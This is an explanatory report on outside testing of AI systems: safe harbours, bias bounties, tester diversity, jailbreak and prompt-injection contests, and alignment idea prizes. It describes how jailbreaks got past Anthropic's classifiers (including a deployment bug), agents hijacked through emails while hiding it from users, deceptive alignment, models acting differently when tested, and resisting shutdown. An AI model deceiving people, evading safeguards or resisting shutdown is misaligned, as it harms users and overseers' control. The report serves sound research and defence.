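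Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked security researchers to try early versions of the form on flaws they had already found. They improved it in response, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. The form could also make the most serious findings more dangerous. A working biological jailbreak is harder to keep secret if 20 organisations receive it than if one does, so a tester might do better to send most of them a warning without the prompt.

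A shared reporting form doesn't protect the tester who fills it in. A company could receive her report through FLARE-AI and then suspend her account, which is one reason FLARE-AI's designers still call for safe harbours.

### What protects testers now

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the major developers' policies and found none that fully protected outside testing. The most important change since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support testers if a third party brings a claim against them over the authorised research.

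This gives testers much of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for two years earlier, at companies that adopt it. HackerOne recommends it but, unlike its older safe harbour for ordinary software, doesn't turn it on by default. A company that adopts it can still exclude jailbreaks from its bounty. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so testers may have to ask about those separately.

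The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. Suppose an airline adopts the safe harbour and runs its customer service chatbot on a model from OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks the chatbot has the airline's permission but may not have OpenAI's. She might not know which company supplied the model.

The developers' own rules suit software research better than AI model testing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic tells researchers in its disclosure policy to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a leaking database, where one record proves the leak and copying a million would harm people. But a researcher who wants to know whether a jailbreak works on 5% or 50% of attempts may need to try it hundreds of times, and it isn't clear that this counts as the minimum.

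Researchers have also asked the American government for help, with little success. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the exemption would have let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI systems to study bias, and share their methods. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that supporters also wanted it to cover research on sexually explicit and copyright-infringing outputs. The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the idea. Opponents argued that the petitioners hadn't shown that the research wouldn't infringe copyright.

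Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports her conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns".

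Perlmutter was largely right about suspensions, since a change in copyright law wouldn't stop Midjourney from closing an account. An exemption could still have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit, which might have reassured a university's lawyers. Her reasoning is also a good argument for a technical safe harbour, because it identifies the company's control over accounts as the main obstacle.

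The U.S. Copyright Office reviews these exemptions every three years and set a deadline of 24 August 2026 for new petitions. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a successful petition wouldn't help anyone testing a model today. Congress could act sooner. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress already encourages companies to protect security research but hasn't done the same for AI safety research.

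European law gives uninvited testers little more to rely on here. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing" in their technical documentation. The wording lets a company use only its own staff for this testing.

### The risk of protecting the wrong people

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before protecting uninvited testers. A criminal could claim to be a researcher as soon as the company caught him. Staff would then have to investigate, and if they believed him, he could continue.

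Supporters reply that a safe harbour depends on conduct, so a person who sells a jailbreak or steals data loses its protection. This answer works well for harms that a company can stop or a court can punish afterwards, but poorly for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon, since a later review can't take the information back. The promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted concerns penalties against accounts, so a developer could presumably keep blocking dangerous answers while leaving a researcher's account open. But that wouldn't help if the researcher's jailbreak had already got past the block.

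Checking every claim to be doing research would also be expensive. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a month for suspicious biology questions, and 50 of them belong to genuine researchers. If a fifth of the other users also claimed to be doing research, staff would have 2,040 claims to check, and only about one in 40 would be true. If each check took two hours, the company would need about 25 full-time employees to do them.

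Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers register before they start. A researcher would give her name, institution, aims, timetable and the subjects on which she expected to break the usage policy. If the company's systems later flagged her account, staff would check whether her questions matched the plan and whether she had followed the disclosure rules. They could suspend a flagged account that had no registration. A registered researcher who lost her account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days. In the example above, staff could set aside almost all of the 1,990 false claims immediately, because few of those users would have registered a plausible project in advance.

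Another proposal would have universities and non-profits, rather than the company, vet researchers. These institutions would receive their own access keys, decide which of their researchers could use them, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The company would have less control over who criticised it, as long as it didn't choose only friendly partners. But a university answerable for misuse may also become cautious and turn down the same projects that a company's lawyers would have refused.

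The 90-day limit on secrecy is harder to defend for jailbreaks than for software. It gives engineers time to repair a flaw before the details become public, but if Google is right that nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks, some will still work after 90 days. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of their proposal need more empirical study, and they allow for stricter rules on the most dangerous findings. A company could reasonably let researchers publish that a biological jailbreak exists and how often it works, while keeping the wording secret for longer.

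Registration puts outsiders at a disadvantage, however. One test for keeping a flagged account open is whether it belongs to someone at a recognised research institution. The microbiology student could probably pass through her university, but the lawyer from Melbourne couldn't, although he has better evidence of skill than most academics. The test brings back the kind of eligibility rule that a safe harbour was supposed to make unnecessary. An independent reviewer could partly fix this by accepting other evidence, such as a contest record or a history of responsible reports, from people without an institution to vouch for them.

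## The case for choosing testers from the groups affected

A safe harbour protects people who test a system but does not influence who they are. If most of them are programmers from a few rich countries, they may overlook the same problems. Some researchers therefore want organisers to select testers so that the group includes people the system could harm.

IMDA, the Singapore government agency responsible for digital technology, gives an example in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). A tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A reader unfamiliar with Singapore would probably see nothing wrong with the story, but the tester recognised local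 stereotypes about each group's vices.

Three separate claims support choosing testers from the groups affected. People from different groups may look for different problems, they may disagree about which answers are harmful, and some may find more problems than others. The third claim matters most to a company that only wants a long list of flaws, but it has the least evidence.

### Opening the door is not enough

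The Algorithmic Justice League, an American organisation concerned with AI's harms, studied whether bug bounties could uncover problems such as unfair decisions as well as security flaws. Its report, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway and colleagues, 2022), sets out the choices an organiser has to make, including whether the company being tested must consent, how to pay participants, when they may publish, how long the programme lasts, and how much of the system they can examine.

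Neither admitting the public nor inviting particular people ensures that the people affected take part. A company could open its bounty to everyone and still hear mainly from people who already use bounty platforms. Kenway and colleagues therefore recommend a serious effort to recruit and keep community advocates as well as researchers, and to pay them fairly. They also warn against overvaluing technical skill. For example, an adviser who has seen 50 tenants wrongly rejected by a screening program may know what to test even if she can't write the code. Their recommendations, as listed in AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), also include guaranteeing some form of public disclosure.

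Few organisers have tried anything like this. For *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) searched in English in November 2024 for programmes that paid outsiders to report bias in AI systems. They found five, all run by American organisations.

| Organiser and year | Who could enter | Prize money | How the organiser judged entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $7,000 | Four judges used a points system covering the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected |
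| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | No known restrictions | $16,000 | Accuracy of the entrant's own model, differences in accuracy between groups, and efficiency of the code |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Members of the public in the United States | $24,000 | A scoring guide in the contest brief |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Security researchers it trusts | Depends on the customer and the bias found | Bugcrowd's severity ratings |
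| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Anyone for two contests; adults who signed a data waiver for another | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest | Staff grading or accuracy tests in the first two contests |

Four of the five contests were open to the public, yet most of the winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. This is unsurprising in Twitter's case, because entrants had to submit code that reproduced the harm. The Department of Defense required no coding, but a security professional, Keith Hoodlet, still came first. Hoodlet found that a language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, biases that a tester can discover without belonging to the group affected.

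Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems, did more to attract other kinds of people. Beginners in its first contest could write prompts by hand. Its third contest, on choosing sites for planting trees, had an essay category. That contest's winners included people with backgrounds in ecology and economics as well as computing.

The scoring can also put some groups at a disadvantage. Twitter gave more points to harms that affected more users, and Kenway and colleagues objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. A company has a reason to fix widespread problems first, but under such a rule a group that makes up 1% of users will come last unless the harm to it is much more severe.

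*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a way to judge entries without relying on anyone's opinion of the harm. An entrant identifies a group for which a model makes too many errors and submits a better model for that group. The organiser then tests the new model on data the entrant hasn't seen. If it makes fewer errors, the organiser can add it to the original without making predictions worse for other groups.

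Suppose a bank's model often underestimates how reliably nurses repay loans. Anyone with the right data can demonstrate this, nurse or not. Kucenko and colleagues report that in a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. But data analysis can't correct for people or facts missing from the data. If the bank has never lent to refugees, its records can't show how the model would misjudge them, while a refugee who has tried to open an account might have a good idea. Data analysis also requires a correct answer to compare predictions with, and there isn't one for whether a joke is degrading.

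### Who finds an answer harmful

The best evidence on that kind of judgement comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which 313 people in the United States attacked a chatbot or rated the results. The attackers produced 8,360 conversations. Each attacker received randomly generated instructions specifying a rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both. About half of the attacks on a group came from its own members.

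Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. For attacks on a particular group, the researchers normally chose raters from that group but also collected some ratings from non-members for comparison.

| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Non-members | p-value |
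|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech conversations rated as breaking the rule | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations rated as breaking the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. Only the result for ratings of hate speech is clearly more than chance. For hate speech and stereotypes together, members flagged 45% of conversations and non-members 39%. (The main text of the paper gives 30% for non-members, but its tables give 38% or 39%.)

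Nine percentage points is a moderate difference, but most of it would not show up in an ordinary panel's results. If members of the targeted group made up a tenth of the raters, and conversations were assigned at random, the panel would flag about 42% of the hate speech conversations, compared with 41% if it included no members. An organiser who wants members' views to affect the result has to send them the relevant conversations, as DeepMind did.

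Members and non-members also seemed to object to different things. Members more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes. Non-members more often flagged conversations in which the model didn't challenge something offensive the user said, and they seemed more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer.

This doesn't prove that the members were right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that affected people have a more legitimate claim to judge offence against their own group. That is a reasonable view about whose opinion should count, but their experiment couldn't test it. The argument is strongest when the harm is mostly in how people experience a remark, and weaker when the dispute is about facts or what a user wanted. In Singapore's exercise, for example, a tester flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who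 was looking for a partner. IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise the answer, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

### Who finds more problems

In the DeepMind study, people weren't clearly better at attacking the model when the target was their own group. They got the model to break some rule more often than non-members did, but got it to break the assigned rule slightly less often, and chance could explain both results. Still, the study can't rule out a useful advantage, because the p-value of 0.10 implies that the true difference in breaking any rule could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point in favour of non-members to 13 points in favour of members.

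Singapore's results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts, mostly in language and culture, from nine Asian countries to look for bias in four models. The experts behaved like ordinary users and flagged answers they considered biased. Reviewers accepted 49% of the 829 flagged answers in English and 67% of the 1,380 in regional languages such as Thai and Korean.

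This suggests that the models' safeguards were weaker outside English, but the difference may partly reflect stricter reviewers, since IMDA's staff and associates judged the English answers and a separate reviewer from each country judged the regional ones. The comparison is also weaker because testers could reuse their English prompts in the regional round. And since nobody from outside a country tested its language, the exercise can't show whether local people find more bias than foreign scholars who speak the language fluently.

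IMDA followed this with an online round for 308 participants from seven countries. Reviewers accepted 61% of the answers these participants flagged, compared with 60% for the invited experts. The experts flagged about four times as many answers per person in half a day as the online participants did in 12 days, but the experts had come to Singapore specifically for the task.

For many technical flaws, a tester's identity has no obvious relevance. The microbiology student's ethnicity doesn't affect whether her jailbreak works. Her knowledge of biology may help, and a company can check that knowledge directly.

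Language is another skill that a company can check. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a second exercise, held in January 2026, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret information from simulated AI applications. Each country's partner institute nominated five people proficient in English and a regional language. They attempted the same seven tasks in both languages.

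IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories. The regional-language attempts succeeded more often in three of them, by 1, 11 and 31 percentage points. They succeeded 11 points less often in the fourth, which consisted of attacks relying on social and cultural norms, where local knowledge might seem most useful.

The same people worked in both languages, so differences between testers can't explain these gaps, though practice might if they did one language first. The results support recruiting people who speak the languages a product's customers use, but not requiring people who test a chatbot in Vietnamese to be Vietnamese citizens.

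### What testers think to look for

Hoodlet could find discrimination against pregnant women partly because the Department of Defense had asked testers to look for bias against particular groups. The case for involving affected people may be stronger earlier, when someone decides what testers should look for.

Before Singapore's first exercise, IMDA asked participants from each country to choose the kinds of bias that concerned them most. Indians put caste first. South Koreans included physical appearance, and the Vietnamese included age, because prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young. A standard list of biases written for American users would have missed caste. The participants were deciding which problems deserved attention, whereas Hong and Page's claim is that varied teams are better at solving a problem.

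Once someone has named a problem, instructions can direct other people to it. Weidinger and colleagues compared about 4,000 of their conversations at DeepMind with similar numbers from two earlier red-teaming efforts. One of these was a three-day public contest at DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention, in August 2023, where participants tested eight models. A computer grouped the conversations by similarity, and the researchers labelled the groups. Racism and bias about gender or race accounted for 42% of the DeepMind conversations but only 3% of those from DEF CON, where contestants spent more of their time on personal data, passwords, and questions about how the models had been trained.

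The organisers set different tasks, and DeepMind had specifically told people to target these subjects, so the results don't show that hackers are indifferent to racism. Because DeepMind assigned the targets at random, its study also can't show what members of different groups would have chosen for themselves.

The researchers included a fourth set of conversations, which ordinary chatbot users had reported because the model did something undesirable. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with at most 1.3% in any red-teaming set. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but it suggests that a company could learn what to test by reading customer complaints as well as by recruiting a more varied panel.

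### How far a few people can speak for a group

A demographic label is often a poor guide to what someone knows. DeepMind's study used four racial categories, including "Asian". That category would include people from all nine countries in Singapore's first exercise, whose participants disagreed about which biases mattered most. DeepMind's system could match a Korean American rater to a remark about caste. It would be better to choose raters for that remark by their experience of caste discrimination than by their ethnicity.

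Small teams are a further difficulty. Singapore's first exercise averaged six experts per country. If a fifth of a country's people share a particular concern, a random group of six has a 26% chance of including none of them. These groups weren't random either, since IMDA worked with universities, companies and public research bodies to find participants. Indonesia's team ranked prejudice about wealth and education as its main concern, but IMDA's partner there was the national research agency, so presumably few of the team were poor.

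Even in the United States, DeepMind couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as it wanted. Only 1.9% of its participants, or about six people, described themselves as non-binary. Six people can alert a company to a problem it hadn't considered, but they are too few to show what proportion of non-binary users would object to an answer. The company also shouldn't present their approval as that of all non-binary users.

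Some critics think better recruitment doesn't solve the main problem. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), which drew on a workshop about queer people's views of bias bounties, points out that companies write the scoring rules and the public rarely has a say in how they judge findings. Its claim that bounties can't be effective unless the communities concerned own them goes too far, since Hoodlet found real bias in a contest run by the Department of Defense. But finding a bias doesn't oblige anyone to correct it, and a company that judges complaints against itself has a conflict of interest.

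### Who does the unpleasant work

Choosing testers because a system might harm them can add to the harm. A Black tester may have to spend an afternoon trying to get racist abuse from a chatbot, and then read someone else's attempts. DeepMind's tasks included rest breaks and ways to opt out. The company also paid participants for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they earned the same whether or not they made the model fail.

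Twitter's bounty, by contrast, paid five entrants and gave about 25 others nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* puts the average payment for a single security flaw at over $10,000, which was more than Twitter's entire prize fund. OpenAI's first security awards, however, averaged about $1,300. AlgorithmWatch thinks security bounties pay more because customers and regulators demand security, whereas the people harmed by biased systems are usually not the customers.

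Testing could fall on people who are short of money as well as likely to suffer the harm. Ellis and Stevens interviewed more than 40 bounty workers and security experts for *Bounty Everything*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. According to SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University, Ellis and Stevens warned about relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems. A fair organiser would pay people by the hour when recruiting them for their experience of discrimination, and could still offer a bonus for an unusually important finding.

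Matching also requires people to disclose who they are. A gay man who hasn't told his family may not want his sexuality in a technology company's records. Participants in the queer workshop raised forced outing as a risk of bounties. A community organisation could recruit and pay him, keep his name to itself, and send the company only his ratings and his reasons for them. The company would have to trust the organisation's choice of testers, much as it would have to trust a university that vetted researchers for it.

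## Do open contests find what invited groups miss?

An organiser who picks testers for their background has to guess which differences between people will matter. Open entry avoids that guess but depends on the right people turning up. To compare the two approaches, an organiser could give an open group and an invited group the same system and see what each finds. No company appears to have published such a test, though Anthropic came fairly close with an invited bounty followed by a public challenge in February 2025.

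### Anthropic's invited and public tests

In both the invited bounty and the public challenge, participants had to get past the classifiers protecting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and extract detailed answers to a fixed list of questions about chemical and other weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A post of the same name on Anthropic's website (2025) gives the results of the challenge.

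| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| System | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A later version |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
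| Feedback | Results after filing a report, usually with one retry | Immediate, from an automated grader |
| Answered every question | No single report | Four entrants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The public challenge looks like a clear win for open entry. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a two-person team, did so in the last two. The invited testers put in more hours and did worse. Their best report answered only five of the ten questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would.

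However, four successes is a small number. If each invited tester had been as likely as each public entrant to find a universal jailbreak, there would have been a 58% chance that none of the 183 invited testers found one. If they had been equally likely to answer every question, by whatever method, the chance that none of the 183 did so would have been 11%. So luck could explain the difference even if the two tests had been identical.

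The invited and public trials differed considerably. The safeguard in the invited trial refused nearly half of ordinary requests, which probably made it harder to get past. Anthropic improved the system before the public trial, and in a test on 5,000 ordinary conversations the newer version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The public entrants also learned at once whether an answer was good enough, which Anthropic acknowledges made their task easier than a real attacker's.

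The two participant counts also measure slightly different things. Sharma and colleagues counted invited testers as active if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked at least three of them. The public challenge's count of 339 matches the number of people who passed the first question, so Anthropic seems to have left out everyone who failed it. Including them would lower the public success rate. The groups may also have overlapped, since the announcement didn't bar invited testers from the public challenge.

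Even hours of effort are hard to count, because some people sign up for reasons other than red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of a successor system under largely the same rules. It counts queries only from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because others might have been using their access for something else.

Anthropic's invited group was also not very exclusive, since the company accepted about half of the 800 people who applied. It had an older model, Claude 3 Opus, score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, then admitted the highest scorers. The group included university professors and full-time bounty hunters, but also newcomers. The two tests therefore compared a lightly filtered crowd with an unfiltered one, so we can't learn much from them about a small panel of hand-picked experts.

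The invited testers did find one serious problem. A report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which let the model produce up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that companies should test the software around a safeguard as well as the safeguard itself.

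HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the variety of techniques participants used in the public challenge. That may be right, but HackerOne helped run both tests and sells access to its community of testers. Sharma and colleagues report that the invited testers also used a wide range of techniques.

### How much depends on a few people

Gray Swan has published results from larger contests, but without an invited group for comparison. Kahn reports that when Gray Swan launched the Arena in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The Arena's channel on the chat service Discord grew to about 15,000 people.

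Far fewer people compete in any one contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in March and April 2025 in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in late 2025. Participants in the second contest had to hijack an agent through material it read while working, such as an email or web page, and usually had to keep the user from noticing.

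| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participation may have dropped simply because there was less prize money, which fell as steeply as the number of participants and came to about $86 per participant in both contests. The drop also seems to fit Fredrikson's remark to Kahn, in October 2026, that fewer people are able and willing to do this work now that agents demand more technical skill. But Fredrikson also said that the community of 15,000 had not shrunk, although Gray Swan had worked hard to keep it engaged.

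Participants contributed very unequally. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful, nearly identically worded attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Nine people contributed to one group, but each of the other four came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

If Gray Swan had instead invited 40 of the 464 participants at random, it would have had only about a 9% chance of including the person behind that largest group. This contest is close to the best case for open entry, since one unusually good contestant made a large difference.

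But a sensible organiser would have invited the person who found the weakness if they had already done well in other contests, and an invited group might then have found it with far fewer participants. The lawyer who topped the original Arena would not have been invited on the strength of his CV in 2024, but his result in that contest was reason enough to invite him to later ones. Open contests may therefore be most valuable for discovering good testers, whom a company can later approach directly, as Gray Swan already does.

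The case for continuing to hold open contests depends on how often newcomers win. Gray Swan may already have the data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which concerns a model entered in the October contest, lists six rounds of the hijacking competition between the end of 2025 and August 2026. If the same ten people produced the best attacks in every round, a company could save money by hiring them, but it would lose a great deal by ending open entry if half of those attacks came from newcomers.

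### Thousands of successes, fewer flaws

The totals in the table overstate how productive open contests are. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but someone who changed one word in a successful attack could have both versions counted. They also tested each attack only once per model, and when they later repeated a selection of the successful ones, many failed. A few of the 8,648 successes were probably flukes that a bug bounty would have rejected.

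A company would also learn more from a few dozen attacks that beat the most resistant model than from thousands that only beat weak ones. In the late 2025 contest, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest. The researchers tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus against the other models, and between 44% and 81% succeeded. None of the attacks they selected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

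Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and did not level off. This suggests that a longer contest would have produced more successful attacks. It doesn't show that participants would have kept finding new kinds of weakness, since they could have reused known ones.

Even so, the contests gave developers information they could hardly have got from a few experts. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models in the late 2025 contest, and the website hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't target a particular company. Every model failed sometimes. With that many attackers, a low attack success rate is fairly good evidence that a model is harder to hijack than its rivals, though it doesn't make the model safe.

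### OpenAI's $500,000 contest

In August 2025, OpenAI held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to find flaws in its new model gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download the model and attack it on their own computer, so vetting the contestants wouldn't have kept malicious people from using it.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, explains that the $500,000 prize fund was for vulnerabilities nobody had identified before. The contest covered much more than jailbreaks, including lying and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' aims (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*).

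According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), the contest attracted over 5,900 participants but only just over 600 entries. Some people worked in teams, but many others probably looked at the task and gave up. Similarly, most InnoCentive users who read a problem never submitted a solution.

The winners who publicised their success were mostly people who already worked on AI. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, was in the top ten. Shuo Chen, a researcher at the Munich machine learning centre MCML, led a team that reached the top 20. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner describes winning an honourable mention for an entry that built on earlier research into whether a model performs differently when it recognises a test. These winners may not be typical, since companies and universities are more likely than hobbyists to issue press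 releases.

DEF CON's AI Village, which runs AI events at the hackers' convention, had already tried to get beyond simple jailbreaks in 2024. It asked contestants to find major flaws missing from the model card, a document that sets out what a model is supposed to do. The winner of the grand prize for the best single submission describes the experience in *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This winner, too, already knew the subject.

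### Prizes for research ideas, 2017 to 2023

AI safety organisations held contests for research ideas years before developers began paying for jailbreaks. These contests are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what happens when an organiser invites the public to work on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

The largest contest was about eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief replaces the diamond with a photograph held in front of the camera. The system might work out that the diamond is gone but still tell its owner that it is there. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that then had two researchers, offered prizes for ways to train a system to report what it knows.

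*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), let people enter as often as they liked but in effect paid them only for their best proposal. ARC sometimes published a counterexample, a situation in which a proposed method would fail, and new entries then had to overcome it too. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for the same mistake, but it also made the contest harder for late entrants.

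The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of those people a total of $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. Marks later spoke at the closing event of OpenAI's Kaggle contest, by which time he was an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

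The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the organisers were surprised by the number and quality of the entries, several of which contained tricks or counterexamples they hadn't seen. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the organisers admitted they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be.

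That similarity matters because the best-of-many calculation assumes independent attempts. Everyone who entered had read the same long document from ARC, and presumably many had the same first thought. The 197 proposals may have contained only a few dozen different ideas.

ARC may not have minded much if entrants repeated its own work. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* claims that the contest was mostly for finding people ARC might hire. Someone who independently finds an approach that took ARC's researchers months has shown that she can do the job, even if her proposal is useless to them. But an organisation that recruits this way may hire people who think like its existing staff.

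The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later made a different question central to its work on ELK. It describes this question as how to formalise the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It isn't clear whether the contest contributed anything to this.

The AI Alignment Awards followed soon after, with one contest on goal misgeneralisation and another on the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The shutdown problem is how to build a useful system that won't resist being switched off. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* promised up to $100,000 for exceptional entries and required no experience in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

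The organisers received 118 entries and gave seven final prizes, worth $61,000 in total. The largest was $16,000, so the judges evidently saw nothing close to the $100,000 standard. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* includes the judges' comments, which are often lukewarm. One judge, John Wentworth, wrote that a proposal awarded $11,000 "isn't particularly promising", though he thought it showed an unusually good grasp of part of the problem.

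The two largest prizes in the shutdown contest went to Elliott Thornley and Maximilian Snyder. Thornley proved two theorems about why the problem is hard, and suggested training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Snyder proved that an agent can't consistently satisfy two conditions that both seem desirable. Nate Soares, who judged the contest, expected Snyder's result to be useful for assessing proposed solutions, because anyone who claims to have solved the problem has to say which condition they give up.

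Some of the winners were well-established researchers. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for getting language models to write tests for other models, a method they had used to produce 154 sets of test questions. Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three. He was later a senior author of the Anthropic paper on the invited bounty. The work was good, but the organisers didn't need an open contest to find him.

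Newcomers can quickly lose interest in a contest. Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from 40 to 10 over four rounds between 2017 and 2019. In the discussion under *AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one participant suggested that about 30 people had tried once and given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The participant had felt the same way during the second round. Others suspected that the novelty had worn off.

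In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to challenge its own beliefs about AI. It paid $50,000 for each of the two best essays, one of which argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. But it gave its largest award, $75,000, to a forecasting tournament that staff who kept up with the field had found outside the contest. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the tournament's results were the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views, better than anything the public submitted.

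### Why easily checked findings suit open entry

Red-teaming contests have a better record than contests for ideas, probably mainly because organisers can check the entries easily. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action. Failed attempts made almost no work for the organisers, so they could let a thousand people try even if only one succeeded.

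Adding more entrants to a contest doesn't make its judges better at recognizing good proposals. An expert might spend an hour reading a proposal to solve the shutdown problem and still misjudge it. The judges of the AI Alignment Awards couldn't build each proposed agent and see whether it resisted being switched off, so they had to rely on their sense of which ideas were promising, which depends on what they already believe. A panel that thinks only a completely new theory can make AI safe may undervalue a modest improvement to existing methods, even if the person who proposed it turns out to be right.

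Some research falls between these extremes. A proof is hard to find but easier to check, which may be why Thornley and Snyder did well. The 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could measure this by running the models, and needed reviewers mainly to judge whether a task was important. A funder that wants ideas from the public should look for questions like these, where outsiders can show that their answers are right.

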